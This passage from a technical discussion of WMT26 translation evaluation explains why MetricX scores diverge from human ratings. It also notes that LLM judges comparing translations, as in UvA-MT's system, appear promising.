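- **Instructions.** WMT gave systems instructions for each text, and raters took them into account. TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 ran with their own standard prompts and didn't receive these instructions.
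- **Context.** For spoken texts, MetricX scored each utterance separately, while people judged the whole passage against the video.

The last cause can't explain the whole gap. On spoken texts, where it had selected an open model, PseudoRef was 25.5 points behind Gemini. Without those texts, the gap is still about 12.6 points, recalculated from the published averages.

Some of these problems come from the metric's input, and a language model acting as judge can avoid them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system with judges that compare two translations and consider how well each follows the task's instructions. In human evaluation, UvA-MT's entry scored level with GPT-5.5 on the segments where PseudoRef had chosen an open model, and slightly above GPT-5.5 on the others. This is promising for such judges, but testing their contribution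 would require comparing the system with a version that uses COMET-Kiwi or MetricX in their place.
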